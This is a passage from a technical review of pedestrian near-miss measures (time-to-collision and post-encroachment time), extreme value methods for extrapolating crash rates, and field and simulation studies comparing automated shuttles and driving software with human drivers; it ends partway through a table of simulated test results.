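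Relative validity is enough for deciding between two crossing designs. It cannot support a claim that halving the conflicts would halve the crashes.

Salah and colleagues conclude that no single surrogate measure is valid in every situation, but they consider observed PET suitable for crossing conflicts and for pedestrians and cyclists. They classify measures by the geometry of the encounter and by when each measure becomes available. However, TTC did better than PET in both Lord's and Johnsson's comparisons with crash estimates.

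### Recent evidence from pedestrian crossings

*Are More Interactions at Intersections Related to More Collisions for Pedestrians?* (Cloutier, Lachapelle and Howard, 2019) covered far more sites than Lord but used a much looser measure. Observers recorded 4,286 pedestrian crossings at 60 intersections in four cities in Québec. They counted an interaction whenever a driver's and a pedestrian's paths crossed while the pedestrian was still on the road, and did not measure TTC or PET. The researchers compared the share of crossings that involved an interaction with ten years of pedestrian collisions within 30 metres of each intersection's centre.

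The rank correlation was statistically significant but modest, at 0.34, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly. Intersections with a major road had more interactions (23% of crossings, compared with 14% on local streets) and almost twice as many collisions, so heavier traffic could explain part of the correlation. The abstract gives a total of 358 collisions, but the reported average of 3.97 per intersection implies about 238.

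Cloutier and colleagues compared a rate of interactions per pedestrian with total collisions. An intersection where drivers often cut close to pedestrians could have a high interaction rate but few collisions because few people walk there. The researchers had no pedestrian volumes for the ten years, so they could not calculate collisions per pedestrian.

*SMART Intersections* (Warchol, 2022), a study for Pennsylvania's transport department, measured PET in one week of video from 15 intersections and compared the results with five years of crashes. Software flagged encounters between a vehicle and a pedestrian or cyclist with a PET of 3 seconds or less, and 94% of these involved pedestrians. Engineers then reviewed up to 100 flagged encounters per site and judged from closeness, evasive action and awareness whether each was a real conflict. On average, only 5% were, although the share reached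 28% at one site in Philadelphia.

About 75% of the intersections with a confirmed pedestrian conflict had also had a pedestrian crash in the five years. To judge whether conflicts predict crashes, we would need to compare this with the percentage for intersections with no confirmed conflict. If engineers confirm about five conflicts in every 100 encounters they review, almost every intersection will have at least one, so there was almost no comparison group. The team had also chosen some of the intersections because of their crash history.

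Conflicts and crashes at the same intersection seemed to involve the same type of manoeuvre. Nine intersections had crashes between left-turning vehicles and pedestrians or cyclists, and engineers had confirmed a left-turn conflict at eight of them. They had also confirmed matching conflicts at all nine intersections where vehicles going straight ahead had crashes, and at both intersections with right-turn crashes. This could help an engineer decide which movement to redesign. But if left-turn conflicts occurred at nearly all 15 sites, eight matches out of nine would be unremarkable.

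Intersections with more confirmed conflicts did not have more crashes, nor were they more likely to have had any. This was the study's most direct test of whether conflict counts can rank sites. The cap of 100 reviewed encounters per intersection may partly explain the result. An intersection with 2,000 flagged encounters and one with 200 would each yield about five confirmed conflicts, even if the busier one had ten times as many in total. The null result is therefore weak evidence against PET, but the study gives no numerical evidence for PET either. Warchol nevertheless recommends that agencies use flagged encounters in place of crashes, using the rule that 20 flagged encounters correspond to about one real conflict.

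These studies are far smaller than those that predict pedestrian crashes from traffic. *Examining Pedestrian Crash Frequency, Severity, and Safety in Numbers* (2022) models ten-year pedestrian crash counts at 1,606 traffic signals in Utah, with pedestrian volumes estimated from a year of push-button data. To test TTC or PET fairly, researchers would need to add the measure to a model like this one and check whether it improves predictions at sites not used to fit the model. Neither the Québec nor the Pennsylvania study did this.

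Some recent researchers estimate crash numbers directly from near misses instead of correlating the two across sites. *Trajectory-based real-time pedestrian crash prediction at intersections* (2025) applies an extreme value model to pedestrian encounters with a PET below 5 seconds at nine intersections in Dhaka, Bangladesh. The researchers selected the intersections with the help of police crash records from 2016 to 2020.

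## Can crash rates be extrapolated from near misses?

Researchers can use extreme value theory to estimate crash numbers from near misses alone, but tests involving pedestrians have not yet shown that the estimates are reliable. In the most fully documented test, at six intersections in Bellevue, Washington, the estimates are close to the recorded number of crashes only because the calculation leaves out the number of near misses.

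Extreme value theory describes the largest values in a set of data. Engineers use it, for example, to estimate how high the sea will rise once in a hundred years from a much shorter record. Songchitruksa and Tarko (2004), in *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, worked out how to apply it to post-encroachment times (PETs), using data on vehicles from crossing roads at signalised intersections in Indiana.

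### Placing a crash at zero

Smaller values of time-to-collision and post-encroachment time (PET) are more dangerous, so analysts put a minus sign in front of each value so that the most dangerous values become the largest. A PET of 3 seconds becomes −3, one of 0.2 seconds becomes −0.2, and a crash is any value of zero or more. Analysts then estimate how often the values reach zero, even though the recording may contain none above −0.2.

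Analysts extrapolate crash rates from near misses by fitting a curve to the most extreme observations and extending it to zero. They choose those observations in one of two standard ways.

### Block maxima

One way is to divide the recording into blocks of equal length and keep the highest negated value from each. Songchitruksa and Tarko filmed eight hours of traffic at each site and used 15-minute blocks, which gave up to 32 values per site. Block maxima follow approximately the generalised extreme value distribution:

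G(*z*) = exp{−[1 + *ξ*(*z* − *μ*)/*σ*]^(−1/*ξ*)}

G(*z*) is the probability that the highest value in a block is at most *z*. The location *μ* indicates roughly where the block maxima lie, the scale *σ* how widely they spread, and the shape *ξ* how quickly the tail thins out. The tail has an upper limit if *ξ* is negative and is unbounded otherwise.

The probability of a crash in one block is 1 − G(0), and the expected number of crashes is that probability multiplied by the number of blocks in the period of interest.

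The result depends heavily on the shape. Suppose the location is −4 seconds, the scale is 0.8 seconds, and the crossing is busy for 12 hours a day, which makes 17,520 blocks a year:

| Shape *ξ* | Probability of a crash per block | Crashes per year |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0.00098 | 17 |
| −0.15 | 0.000097 | 1.7 |
| −0.20 | 0 | 0 |

At the twelve sites that Songchitruksa and Tarko modelled, the standard error of the shape parameter ranged from 0.06 to 0.23. Even the smallest error is larger than the steps in the table. They estimated from simulations that a few weeks of PETs would match the precision of three years of crash counts. They also warned that analysts can check how well the curve fits the observed values but often cannot check it beyond them.

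### Peaks over a threshold

Block maxima waste data, because a block with three near misses contributes only one value. The alternative is to keep every value beyond a threshold *u*. If the threshold is high enough, the amounts *y* by which values exceed it follow approximately the generalised Pareto distribution:

G(*y*) = 1 − (1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

The values beyond the threshold are called exceedances. For a threshold of −1.5 seconds, a crash is an exceedance of at least 1.5 seconds. If *d* is the distance from the threshold to zero, the probability that an exceedance is a crash is

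(1 + *ξd*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

or zero if the expression in brackets is negative, because the tail then ends before it reaches a crash.

A lenient threshold brings in ordinary encounters that do not follow the formula, while a strict one leaves too few values to fit. Analysts usually choose with the help of two kinds of plot:

- The mean residual life plot shows the average exceedance for each possible threshold. Under the generalised Pareto distribution this average is *σ*/(1 − *ξ*), and it changes in a straight line as the threshold moves, so analysts look for the point where the plot becomes straight.
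- Parameter stability plots show the fitted shape, and the scale adjusted for the threshold (*σ* − *ξu*). Both should stay constant once the threshold is high enough.

Where a wobbly line becomes straight is a matter of judgement. In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) simulated the same hour of traffic five times at each of five intersections in Leeds. At one of them, the plots led to TTC thresholds ranging from 1.1 to 1.6 seconds. Other researchers instead use the most extreme 10% or 12% of values.

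*Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation in peak over threshold* (Yue, Guo and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the threshold from the data. The model fits one distribution to ordinary conflicts and a generalised Pareto distribution to extreme ones, and the threshold is the point where the two meet. At three intersections in Surrey, British Columbia, this gave better crash estimates than thresholds chosen from plots. The analyst still has to choose the distribution for ordinary conflicts, and performance varied among the five that the researchers tried.

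### One intersection in Bellevue

*Steering the Future* (Alozi, 2023) reports a test that Alozi and Hussein first published in 2022. It used 83.6 hours of traffic camera data from six signalised intersections, which included 6,072 conflicts between pedestrians and human-driven vehicles, defined as encounters with a PET of 5 seconds or less. The city recorded five pedestrian crashes at these intersections between 2015 and 2019.

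The intersection labelled L1 had 889 conflicts. With a threshold of −1.55 seconds, 118 of them were exceedances, and the fitted tail had a scale of 0.547 and a shape of −0.203. The probability of a crash follows in three steps:

1. The expression in brackets is 1 − 0.203 × 1.55 ÷ 0.547 = 0.425.
2. Raised to the power 1 ÷ 0.203 = 4.93, this gives 0.015, the probability that an exceedance is a crash.
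3. Only 118 of the 889 conflicts were exceedances, so the probability per conflict is 0.015 × 118 ÷ 889 = 0.002.

These probabilities are very uncertain. The shape parameter at L1 had a standard error of 0.095. Changing the shape by one standard error in either direction, with the scale unchanged, gives probabilities from 0.002 to 0.034 per exceedance.

Small timing errors can also change the estimate substantially. If the cameras had overestimated every PET by 0.3 seconds, about the error that Kondyli and colleagues found in a commercial system, the true distance to a crash would be 1.25 seconds instead of 1.55. The crash probability per exceedance would then triple to 0.046.

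### From a probability to crashes in five years

Alozi converts the risk into a number of crashes with the formula

*N* = (*T* ÷ *t*) × *R*

where *R* is the risk, *t* the observation period and *T* the period of interest. Five years contain 43,800 hours, so *T* ÷ *t* is 43,800 ÷ 83.6 = 524. Multiplying by the risk per conflict, 0.00196 before rounding, gives 1.0 crash in five years, close to the published estimate of 1.117.

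But 0.00196 is the probability that one conflict is a crash. Multiplying it by the 889 conflicts that occurred in 83.6 hours gives the number of crashes in that time, which is the figure that should be scaled up to five years.

The formula works for Songchitruksa and Tarko because they define risk as the probability of a crash in a 15-minute block. Multiplying that probability by the number of blocks in five years gives a number of crashes. The block maxima already reflect the number of conflicts, since a busier block has more chances to contain a very low PET, whereas a risk per conflict does not account for that number.

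The choice of multiplier changes the estimate for L1 by a factor of almost 900:

| Calculation for L1 | Crashes in five years |
|---|---|
| Risk per conflict × 524 | 1.0 |
| Risk per exceedance × 524 | 7.7 |
| Risk per conflict × 889 conflicts × 524 | 911 |
| Recorded | 2 |

The formula without the count also gives a lower crash estimate the longer the cameras record. If they had recorded the same kind of traffic for twice as long, the risk per conflict would have stayed the same, but the multiplier would have fallen from 524 to 262, halving the estimated number of crashes in five years.

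As a forecast, 911 crashes is obviously far too high. Part of the excess could come from assuming that traffic at night resembles traffic during the recording, but counting only 12 hours a day would still leave about 455. The fitted tail implies 1.7 crashes during the 83.6 hours of video, while the recorded rate of two in five years implies 0.004. The tail therefore overstates the risk several hundredfold, and omitting the number of conflicts happens to cancel most of the error.

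The problem extends beyond Bellevue. Alozi uses the same method to estimate a crash rate for automated vehicles. Liu and colleagues also give a formula that multiplies a tail probability by a ratio of time periods but leaves out the number of conflicts.

### All six intersections

The table gives the published results for the models without covariates, which are extra variables such as vehicle speed.

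| Site | Conflicts | Exceedances | Shape | Estimated crashes | Upper 95% limit | Recorded crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 889 | 118 | −0.203 | 1.1 | 48.5 | 2 |
| L2 | 23 | 7 | −1.226 | 0 | none given | 0 |
| L3 | 206 | 24 | −0.928 | 0 | 365.9 | 0 |
| L4 | 615 | 114 | −0.430 | 0 | 36.4 | 1 |
| L5 | 479 | 67 | −0.491 | 0 | 85.1 | 0 |
| L6 | 3,860 | 129 | −0.265 | 0.9 | 13.2 | 2 |

The estimates total about two crashes, compared with five recorded. Alozi considers the results reliable enough to apply the method to automated vehicles. However, every interval with an upper limit starts at zero, so the intervals would still have included the recorded number if L1 had had either no crashes or forty.

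The three correct predictions of zero crashes, at L2, L3 and L5, are weaker evidence than they seem, because the fitted models make a crash impossible for any number of crossings over any period. When the shape parameter *ξ* is negative, the tail ends at *u* − *σ*/*ξ*, which corresponds to a PET of 0.44 seconds at L2, 1.16 seconds at L3 and 0.25 seconds at L5. Estimates of the shape also become unreliable below −0.5 and usually fail below −1, which rules out the L2 model and casts doubt on the L3 model.

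Including the number of conflicts would leave the three estimates of zero unchanged. Based on the published parameters, the estimate at L4 would rise from almost zero to about six crashes, and the estimate at L6 would rise to well over a thousand.

Counting conflicts separates the sites with crashes from those without at least as well as the extreme value models do. The three intersections with the most conflicts are the three that had crashes, but the models gave one of them, L4, the same estimate of zero as the sites without crashes. A sample of six sites and five crashes is too small to show which method is better, but it provides no evidence that the extreme value models improve on a conflict count.

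Adding covariates narrowed the intervals. Alozi let the scale parameter depend on whether the vehicle was turning and on the speeds of the vehicle and the pedestrian. At L1, the upper limit fell from 48.5 to 28.1, while the estimate changed little, from 1.12 to 1.18. At L4, the estimate rose from 0 to 0.17. These models still have the scaling problem because they use the same formula to convert risk into crashes.

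Schroeder, Alyamani and colleagues, a student team in a design competition, analysed Bellevue data on conflicts between all types of road user, using a lenient PET threshold of 5 seconds. They first defined a crash as a PET of zero, but at the intersection of Bellevue Way and NE 8th Street the fitted tail ended at about 0.99 seconds, so the model predicted no crashes there. The city had recorded 49 crashes of all kinds at the intersection in five years. The team therefore redefined a crash as a PET of 1.0019 seconds, which made the model match that count. The adjusted model may be useful for tracking later changes at the intersection, but it did not predict the 49 crashes, because it was fitted to them.

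### A corridor in Miami

Pedestrian crashes are often spread along a road, so a camera at one intersection misses most of them. Singh, Ali and Haque (2024) instead used automated vehicles as moving sensors in *A Bayesian extreme value theory modelling framework to assess corridor-wide pedestrian safety*. They used the public Argoverse recordings to extract the paths of vehicles and pedestrians within 200 metres of the test cars on an arterial road in Miami, and computed PETs wherever the paths crossed. The study therefore concerns pedestrian safety along the whole road, not the safety of the test cars.

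The researchers fitted models to both block maxima and peaks over a threshold, with traffic volumes and average speeds as covariates. Both approaches gave reasonable estimates of the historical number of pedestrian crashes, but block maxima gave a closer average estimate and more accurate confidence intervals.

This result is more encouraging than the one from Bellevue, but it comes from a single corridor. One match between an estimated and a recorded crash frequency cannot show whether the method would rank a dangerous road above a safe one. A moving sensor also makes it harder to convert a risk into crashes per year, because each stretch of road is in view only while a test car is nearby. The analyst first has to work out how much traffic the sensors observed.

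*A Corridor-Level Pedestrian Crash Risk Assessment Framework Using Autonomous Vehicle Sensor Data* (Singh, 2023), the thesis behind the paper, suggests using such data to find zones of high pedestrian risk across a road network. Testing that use would require many zones with known crash records.

### Giving pedestrians a head start

Extreme value theory may be more useful for before-and-after comparisons. If a model overestimates crashes 450-fold both before and after a change to a crossing, the error cancels out when the analyst divides one estimate by the other, so the percentage change could still be right.

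Several studies have evaluated the leading pedestrian interval, a signal setting that gives pedestrians the walk sign a few seconds before turning drivers get a green light. With a five-second head start, someone walking at 1.4 metres per second is 7 metres into the road before the first car may move.

Guo and others (2020) fitted a peaks-over-threshold model to conflicts at two signalised intersections in Vancouver. According to Alozi, their estimates of serious conflicts fell by about 18–21% after the city introduced the head start. Engineers would expect a decrease, but the figure measures conflicts and doesn't show that pedestrian crashes fell by the same share.

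Hewett, Fawcett and colleagues, in *Using extreme value theory to evaluate the leading pedestrian interval road safety*, designed a larger study in a North American city. Pedestrians were given a five-second head start at one crossing at each of eight intersections, while seven other intersections stayed as they were. The data covered 12 hours a day from March to June 2018, before the change, and from August to October, after it. Pedestrian numbers and driving conditions differ between spring and autumn, so without the untreated intersections an analyst could mistake a seasonal change for an effect of the signals.

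A before-and-after study still has to count conflicts. If giving pedestrians a head start halves their encounters with turning cars, but the remaining encounters are just as close, the risk per conflict does not change. An analyst who compared only the fitted tails would wrongly conclude that the treatment had failed.

### Near misses that come in clusters

The formulas assume that exceedances are independent, but near misses tend to cluster in busy hours or when one driver meets a group of pedestrians. If 118 exceedances come in clusters of three, there are only about 39 independent events, and confidence intervals based on 118 will be too narrow.

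The usual remedy is declustering. As Hewett and colleagues describe it, a cluster ends once a chosen number of consecutive values fall below the threshold, and the analyst keeps only the most extreme value in each cluster. Related events still count as independent if the chosen number is too low, and little data remains if it is too high. Hewett and colleagues therefore also used a model in which each value depends on the one before, which let them keep every exceedance. Alozi took a simpler approach in Bellevue, counting each group crossing as one event and using the PET of the last pedestrian to pass in front of the vehicle.

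Songchitruksa and Tarko preferred block maxima because neighbouring blocks affect each other less than neighbouring events do. Most later researchers have preferred peaks over a threshold because that method uses more of the data. It is still unclear which method is better, since block maxima were more accurate in Miami but a recent study in Athens favoured peaks over a threshold.

### Four hours of video in Athens

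Kalantari, Chaudhry and colleagues, in *A Hybrid Extreme Value Theory Framework for Adaptive Pedestrian Crash Risk Estimation*, analysed four hours of video from a signalised crossing in central Athens. Of 2,844 encounters, 2,348 remained after declustering and cleaning. The researchers tested 12 thresholds and settled on a minimum TTC of 1.013 seconds, which left 54 exceedances. They then fitted four models:

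| Model | Risk per encounter | Crashes per year |
|---|---|---|
| Block maxima | 0.069 | 1.90 |
| Generalised Pareto | 0.021 | 0.57 |
| Generalised Pareto, Bayesian | 0.021 | 0.57 |
| Alternative tail model | 0.006 | 0.17 |
| Recorded crashes | – | 0.57 |

The exact match between the generalised Pareto models and the recorded crash frequency seems to come from calibration and is not a successful prediction. Kalantari and colleagues calibrated the crash frequencies, each of which is the risk multiplied by about 27. The 95% interval of the Bayesian model, 0.156 to 1.463 crashes a year, is also identical to the interval around the recorded frequency.

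Taken literally, a risk of 0.021 in each of 2,348 encounters would imply about 49 crashes in four hours, which is impossible. The informative result is that the models' estimates from the same video differed elevenfold, depending only on which curve the researchers fitted.

### Traffic conditions and habits in Dhaka

Covariates let the tail of the fitted distribution change with conditions. Songchitruksa and Tarko found that including the number of short PETs in each 15-minute block as a covariate improved the fit at all twelve sites. At one site, each additional PET below 4.5 seconds moved the location parameter 0.3 seconds closer to a crash. Part of this effect would occur even if every encounter were equally dangerous, because the shortest of twenty PETs is usually shorter than the shortest of five.

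*Trajectory-based real-time pedestrian crash prediction at intersections* treats each signal cycle as a block and relates the tail of the near-miss distribution to traffic flow and speed. Estimated crash risk rose with the number and speed of motor vehicles and with the number of pedestrians, and fell when pedestrians walked faster. Models that allowed these relationships to curve fitted better than linear models.

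Even so, the standard calculation predicted too many crashes. The researchers attribute this to people in Dhaka habitually crossing through moving traffic and accepting very small gaps, which makes low PETs normal there. Adding a correction for habitual risk-taking reduced the overestimate. But if the same PET implies a different crash risk in Dhaka than in Miami, a tail fitted to PETs alone cannot give the crash rate in either city. The correction has to come from measurements of local behavior or from crash records.

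### Does the tail lead to a crash?

Extrapolation assumes that crashes are at the extreme end of the same distribution as near misses. This requires one of the two views that Güttinger distinguished, that a crash is a conflict in which evasive action failed. If crashes have other causes, even a perfect fit to the near misses provides little information about crashes.

Suppose a crossing has 200,000 encounters between drivers and pedestrians a year. One driver in 10,000 does not see the pedestrian, which makes 20 such drivers a year, and one of the 20 hits someone. Two weeks of video would contain about 7,700 encounters and, on average, fewer than one of these drivers. The tail of a distribution fitted to that video would therefore describe attentive drivers. If phone use doubled the number of drivers who do not see the pedestrian, crashes would double, but the fitted tail would hardly change.

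Extrapolation can also overestimate crashes. If the tail contains many controlled encounters, such as drivers rolling slowly behind pedestrians, the fitted curve continues smoothly to zero and predicts crashes that never happen. This may be why the Bellevue tail implies hundreds of crashes once the number of conflicts is included, and why the uncorrected estimates in Dhaka were too high. Separating slow encounters from fast ones, or using a measure that includes speed, would address this more directly than choosing a better threshold.

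Yue and colleagues drew on earlier work in which the best model allowed a sudden jump in the distribution between ordinary and extreme conflicts. They interpret the jump as a sign that different mechanisms produce the two. A second jump could exist between extreme conflicts and crashes, and researchers could not detect it from near-miss data alone.

The Leeds simulations show that a model can produce realistic near misses without producing realistic crashes. Liu and colleagues used a machine-learning model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic, and its simulated vehicles had TTC values similar to those of real drivers. When the researchers fitted tail estimates of the crash rate to each simulated hour separately and averaged them, the results were consistent with the crash record at all five intersections. When they combined the five hours before fitting, only three of the five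 estimates were consistent with the record, and one fell from 1.79 crashes a year to 0.01. Crashes that occurred in the simulation itself, scaled up to a year, came to zero at some intersections and 47,304 at another, where the police had recorded fewer than three a year.

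## Do encounters with automated vehicles differ from encounters with human drivers?

In field comparisons so far, automated shuttles left pedestrians more time than human drivers did. Much of the difference comes from the shuttles' low speeds, gentle braking and long waits, which do not indicate how often an automated vehicle would fail to respond to a pedestrian. In a simulated test at the University of Michigan, driving software usually waited several seconds for pedestrians at a marked crossing but hit most of those who crossed elsewhere.

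### A shuttle at an Italian zebra crossing

Avignone, Bassani and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating unsignalized crosswalk safety in the age of autonomous vehicles*, report the full results of the video analysis at the hospital crossing described earlier. They recorded 24 hours of afternoon traffic typical of weekdays, over eight days, in one lane of a two-lane road without signals. Two automated shuttles used the lane during technical trials, without passengers. There were 33 encounters between a pedestrian and a shuttle, and 135 between a pedestrian and a human-driven car, van or bus.

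| Measure | Vehicle | Mean | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum TTC | human-driven | 2.89 s | 1.31 s | 0.33 s | 7.95 s |
| Minimum TTC | shuttle | 3.66 s | 2.28 s | 1.82 s | 11.20 s |
| PET | human-driven | 2.00 s | 0.94 s | 0.65 s | 5.44 s |
| PET | shuttle | 7.65 s | 3.80 s | 4.18 s | 22.30 s |

The researchers classed a minimum time-to-collision (TTC) below 1.5 seconds as a serious conflict and a post-encroachment time (PET) of 3 seconds or less as a conflict. No shuttle encounter met either criterion. The shuttles always gave way to the pedestrian, while human drivers failed to in 20% of encounters.

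The two PET distributions hardly overlap, and the difference is statistically significant. The distributions of minimum TTC did not differ significantly (p = 0.415), but the test was weak at detecting differences in how often serious conflicts occur. It measures the largest vertical gap between two cumulative curves, and with samples of 33 and 135, that gap has to reach about 26 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level. If 10% of human-driven encounters and no shuttle encounters were serious conflicts, the test could not detect that difference.

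A share of 10% is plausible. Avignone and colleagues found that a lognormal curve fitted the data best, and one with the human drivers' mean and standard deviation puts about 10% of encounters below 1.5 seconds. At that rate, 33 encounters would include about three serious conflicts on average, and the chance of seeing none would be about 3%. The lack of serious conflicts in the shuttles' 33 encounters is therefore modest evidence that their rate was lower than the human drivers'. But the shuttles' true rate could still be as high as 9%, since at that rate a sample of 33 would contain no serious conflicts about one time in twenty.

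The lowest values in the table are a limited basis for comparing the two groups. Even if both groups had identical distributions, the lowest of all 168 values would belong to a human driver four times out of five, because there were more human drivers. The researchers also labelled the shuttles by hand because the detection software did not recognise them. If the software's detections of the other vehicles were less steady than the hand labels, the errors would have lowered those vehicles' minimum TTC.

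### Slow approaches and long waits

Because the shuttles always gave way, their PET includes the time they spent waiting after the pedestrian had left their path. The shuttles stayed still until the pedestrian had crossed the whole road, then pulled away slowly, whereas human drivers tended to leave as soon as their path was clear.

As in the earlier example of an emergency stop, such a wait lengthens PET without making the approach safer. Suppose a human driver and a shuttle each stop 2 metres short of the point where a pedestrian crosses their path. Once the pedestrian has cleared that point, the driver accelerates at 2 metres per second squared and reaches it after 1.4 seconds, which is the PET. The shuttle waits 3 seconds while the pedestrian walks the remaining 4.2 metres to the kerb, then accelerates at 0.5 metres per second squared, so its PET is 5.8 seconds.

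Under the formula given earlier for a standing pedestrian, gentler braking also raises minimum TTC. A vehicle that brakes at 3 metres per second squared and stops 3 metres from the pedestrian has a minimum TTC of 1.4 seconds, which counts as a serious conflict. A shuttle that brakes at 1 metre per second squared and stops at the same distance has a minimum TTC of 2.4 seconds.

Avignone and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the low speed and gentle acceleration and braking that the supplier chose for the trial. They suggest adjusting these settings so that the shuttles delay other traffic less. If the operator shortened the wait, PET would fall by several seconds, even if the shuttle detected pedestrians and stopped for them as before.

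The comparison therefore supports only the conclusion that these shuttles, with these settings, gave pedestrians more room at this crossing than ordinary traffic did. To isolate the effect of automation, researchers would need to compare the shuttles with similar ones driven by people at the same speeds.

Extreme value theory cannot solve this problem. Researchers using the Bellevue method would look for PETs below about 1.5 seconds, and the Italian shuttles had none. A higher threshold could include shuttle encounters, but it would select those with the shortest waits, which may not be the ones with the most dangerous approaches.

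### Shuttle trials elsewhere

Beauchamp, Saunier and Cloutier (2022), in *Study of automated shuttle interactions in city traffic*, used video from two 2019 pilot projects in Québec. The shuttles were partially automated and an operator always supervised them, according to Beauchamp's (2020) thesis on the same pilots. The shuttles followed fixed routes at low speed on streets with little traffic.

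De Ceunynck, Pelssers and colleagues (2022), in *Interact or counteract*, filmed shuttles in Oslo at five locations along a 1.2-kilometre route with varied traffic. According to Avignone and colleagues' summary of the study, the shuttles behaved more safely than human drivers, moved slowly and correctly gave way at crossings. The conflict measures also varied greatly from site to site, so the Italian results call for caution because they come from one lane at one crossing.

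A cautious shuttle can also create danger that its own TTC and PET do not measure. A report for the Minnesota Department of Transportation includes anecdotes of drivers aggressively following a slow automated shuttle or overtaking it at crossings. If a shuttle stops for a pedestrian and the driver behind pulls out to pass, the shuttle may have a PET of 8 seconds while the overtaking car nearly hits the same person. To detect this, a study has to count the pedestrian's encounters with every nearby vehicle.

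PET and minimum TTC also depend on which vehicle passes first. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) compared encounters between vehicles in recordings from Waymo, which operates automated taxis, and Lyft. Both measures were higher when an automated vehicle followed a human-driven one through the conflict area. When the human driver went second, the values were closer to those between two human drivers. The second vehicle has more control over PET because it can wait longer or leave sooner. The Lyft results are less certain because, as described earlier, it is unclear who was driving.

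The Italian shuttles always passed after the pedestrian, so their long post-encroachment times do not measure the margins pedestrians leave when they cross behind a shuttle.

### Changes in pedestrian behaviour

Pedestrians may behave differently around automated vehicles than around human drivers. In Italy, 12% of pedestrians who met an automated shuttle stopped for at least a second while crossing, compared with 24% of those who met a human driver. Avignone and colleagues suggest that the shuttles were more predictable and gave people confidence. Another explanation is that one in five human drivers did not give way, which would force some pedestrians to stop. The 12% represents only four people, so chance could also explain the difference.

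Pedestrians could eventually accept smaller safety margins as they become more confident around automated vehicles. Hulse, in *Pedestrians perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours*, discusses Millard-Ball's (2018) argument that pedestrians may take more risks around automated vehicles if they expect them to be cautious and obey the law. If people began stepping out when a vehicle was 3 seconds away instead of 5, TTC would start lower even if the vehicle responded as before. Researchers might then conclude that automated vehicles had become more dangerous, when part of the change came from pedestrians trusting them more.

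Experiments can hold the vehicle's behaviour constant, but most have no human-driven vehicle for comparison. In *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments*, Del Re, Certad and colleagues (2025) used a small robot on a fixed route across a university campus in Linz, Austria. The robot represented an automated tram, but a person controlled it remotely. Ten participants walked back and forth across its route while answering trivia questions on a phone, sometimes wearing headphones. In some trials, the robot, the phone or both warned them.

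The researchers recorded complete paths for 187 of 224 encounters. Among people who crossed ahead of the robot, PET averaged 2.97 seconds without a warning and 3.41 seconds with one, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Warnings did significantly lengthen PET for people wearing headphones. However, the researchers calculated PET by dividing the robot's distance by its speed when the pedestrian left its path, so it is a predicted margin that would differ from the observed PET if the robot changed speed.

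Warnings also raised the share of people who stopped to let the robot pass from 3% to 18%. The researchers calculated PET only for people who crossed first, so those who stopped were excluded. If the people who would have left the smallest gaps stop after a warning, average PET rises even if everyone who still crosses leaves the same gap as before. The change in how many people stopped may therefore be more useful than the change in average PET.

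Ye and colleagues compared automated trucks with automated cars, again without a comparison to human drivers. In virtual reality, 54 adults aged 20 to 29 crossed a two-lane, one-way road. In the near lane, two trucks or two cars approached at 50 km/h and began braking 23 metres from the pedestrian. A car in the far lane either gave way or kept going. Each participant experienced all eight combinations of near-lane vehicle, weather and far-lane behaviour, and three trials with added warnings.

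Participants rated the trucks about 3 points more dangerous than the cars on a 10-point scale. In dry weather, they also left trucks a larger margin than cars in the near lane, as measured by the braking the vehicle needed relative to the braking it used, but this difference disappeared in rain. In the far lane, where a stopped truck could hide the approaching car, improved time advantage was 1.49 seconds lower than with cars in the near lane. People also reached the far lane about a second later when trucks were present. The researchers attributed 27% of the reduction to this delay and interpreted the remaining 73% as the effect of the blocked view. A human-driven truck of the same size would block the view just as much.

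The experiment also shows that a vehicle's programming can directly determine TTC. The researchers set the stopping distance at 11.2 metres for an automated car on a dry road and 22.1 metres for an automated truck in the rain. For a pedestrian standing in the vehicle's path, those settings imply a minimum TTC of about 1.7 seconds for the car and 0.7 seconds for the truck, which would stop less than a metre away.

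In *Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset*, Al-Haideri and Farooq (2026) studied real encounters from nuScenes in which 137 adults crossed in front of the recording car. They modelled whether each person sped up or slowed down from one second to the next. The model suggests that people tend to speed up when a car approaches from ahead and slow down when it approaches from behind.

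The evidence is weak. The model predicted 58% of choices correctly, compared with 52% for always guessing "slow down". Four of the eight reported t-statistics exceed 100 in absolute value, which is hard to reconcile with such poor predictions. A more basic problem is that the study treats the nuScenes cars as automated although, as explained earlier, people drove them. Its results therefore describe how pedestrians respond to human driving in a car fitted with sensors.

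Simulated pedestrians can distort a comparison even more. *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* (2026) tested automated vehicles with the default pedestrian from the CARLA driving simulator and with a pedestrian model based on human behaviour. The default pedestrian often accepted gaps as short as 6 seconds and was involved in several collisions, most often when the vehicle started 10 to 14 seconds away. PETs and collision counts from such tests depend on the pedestrian model as well as the vehicle.

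### The Michigan test of Autoware

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, free software for automated driving, in a simulation of a Michigan test track. Two of the 14 kinds of traffic situation involved a pedestrian crossing in front of the vehicle, which was travelling at 5 metres per second (18 km/h). The pedestrian used a marked crossing in one and, in the other, walked along the roadside before suddenly turning into the road.

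The researchers varied the pedestrian's speed and distance and graded each case by how hard the vehicle would have to brake. They left out cases that needed almost no braking and those in which no vehicle could avoid a collision, then ran each remaining case three times.

| Result | Away from a crossing | At a marked crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 99 | 150 |
| Collisions | 78 (79%) | 0 |
| Vehicle passed ahead of the pedestrian | 15 | 0 |
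| Vehicle gave way | 6 | 150 |
| Delay before braking, where reported | 1.0–3.1 s | 0.6–1.5 s |
| PET when the vehicle gave way | 4.7–6.1 s | mostly 2 s or more |

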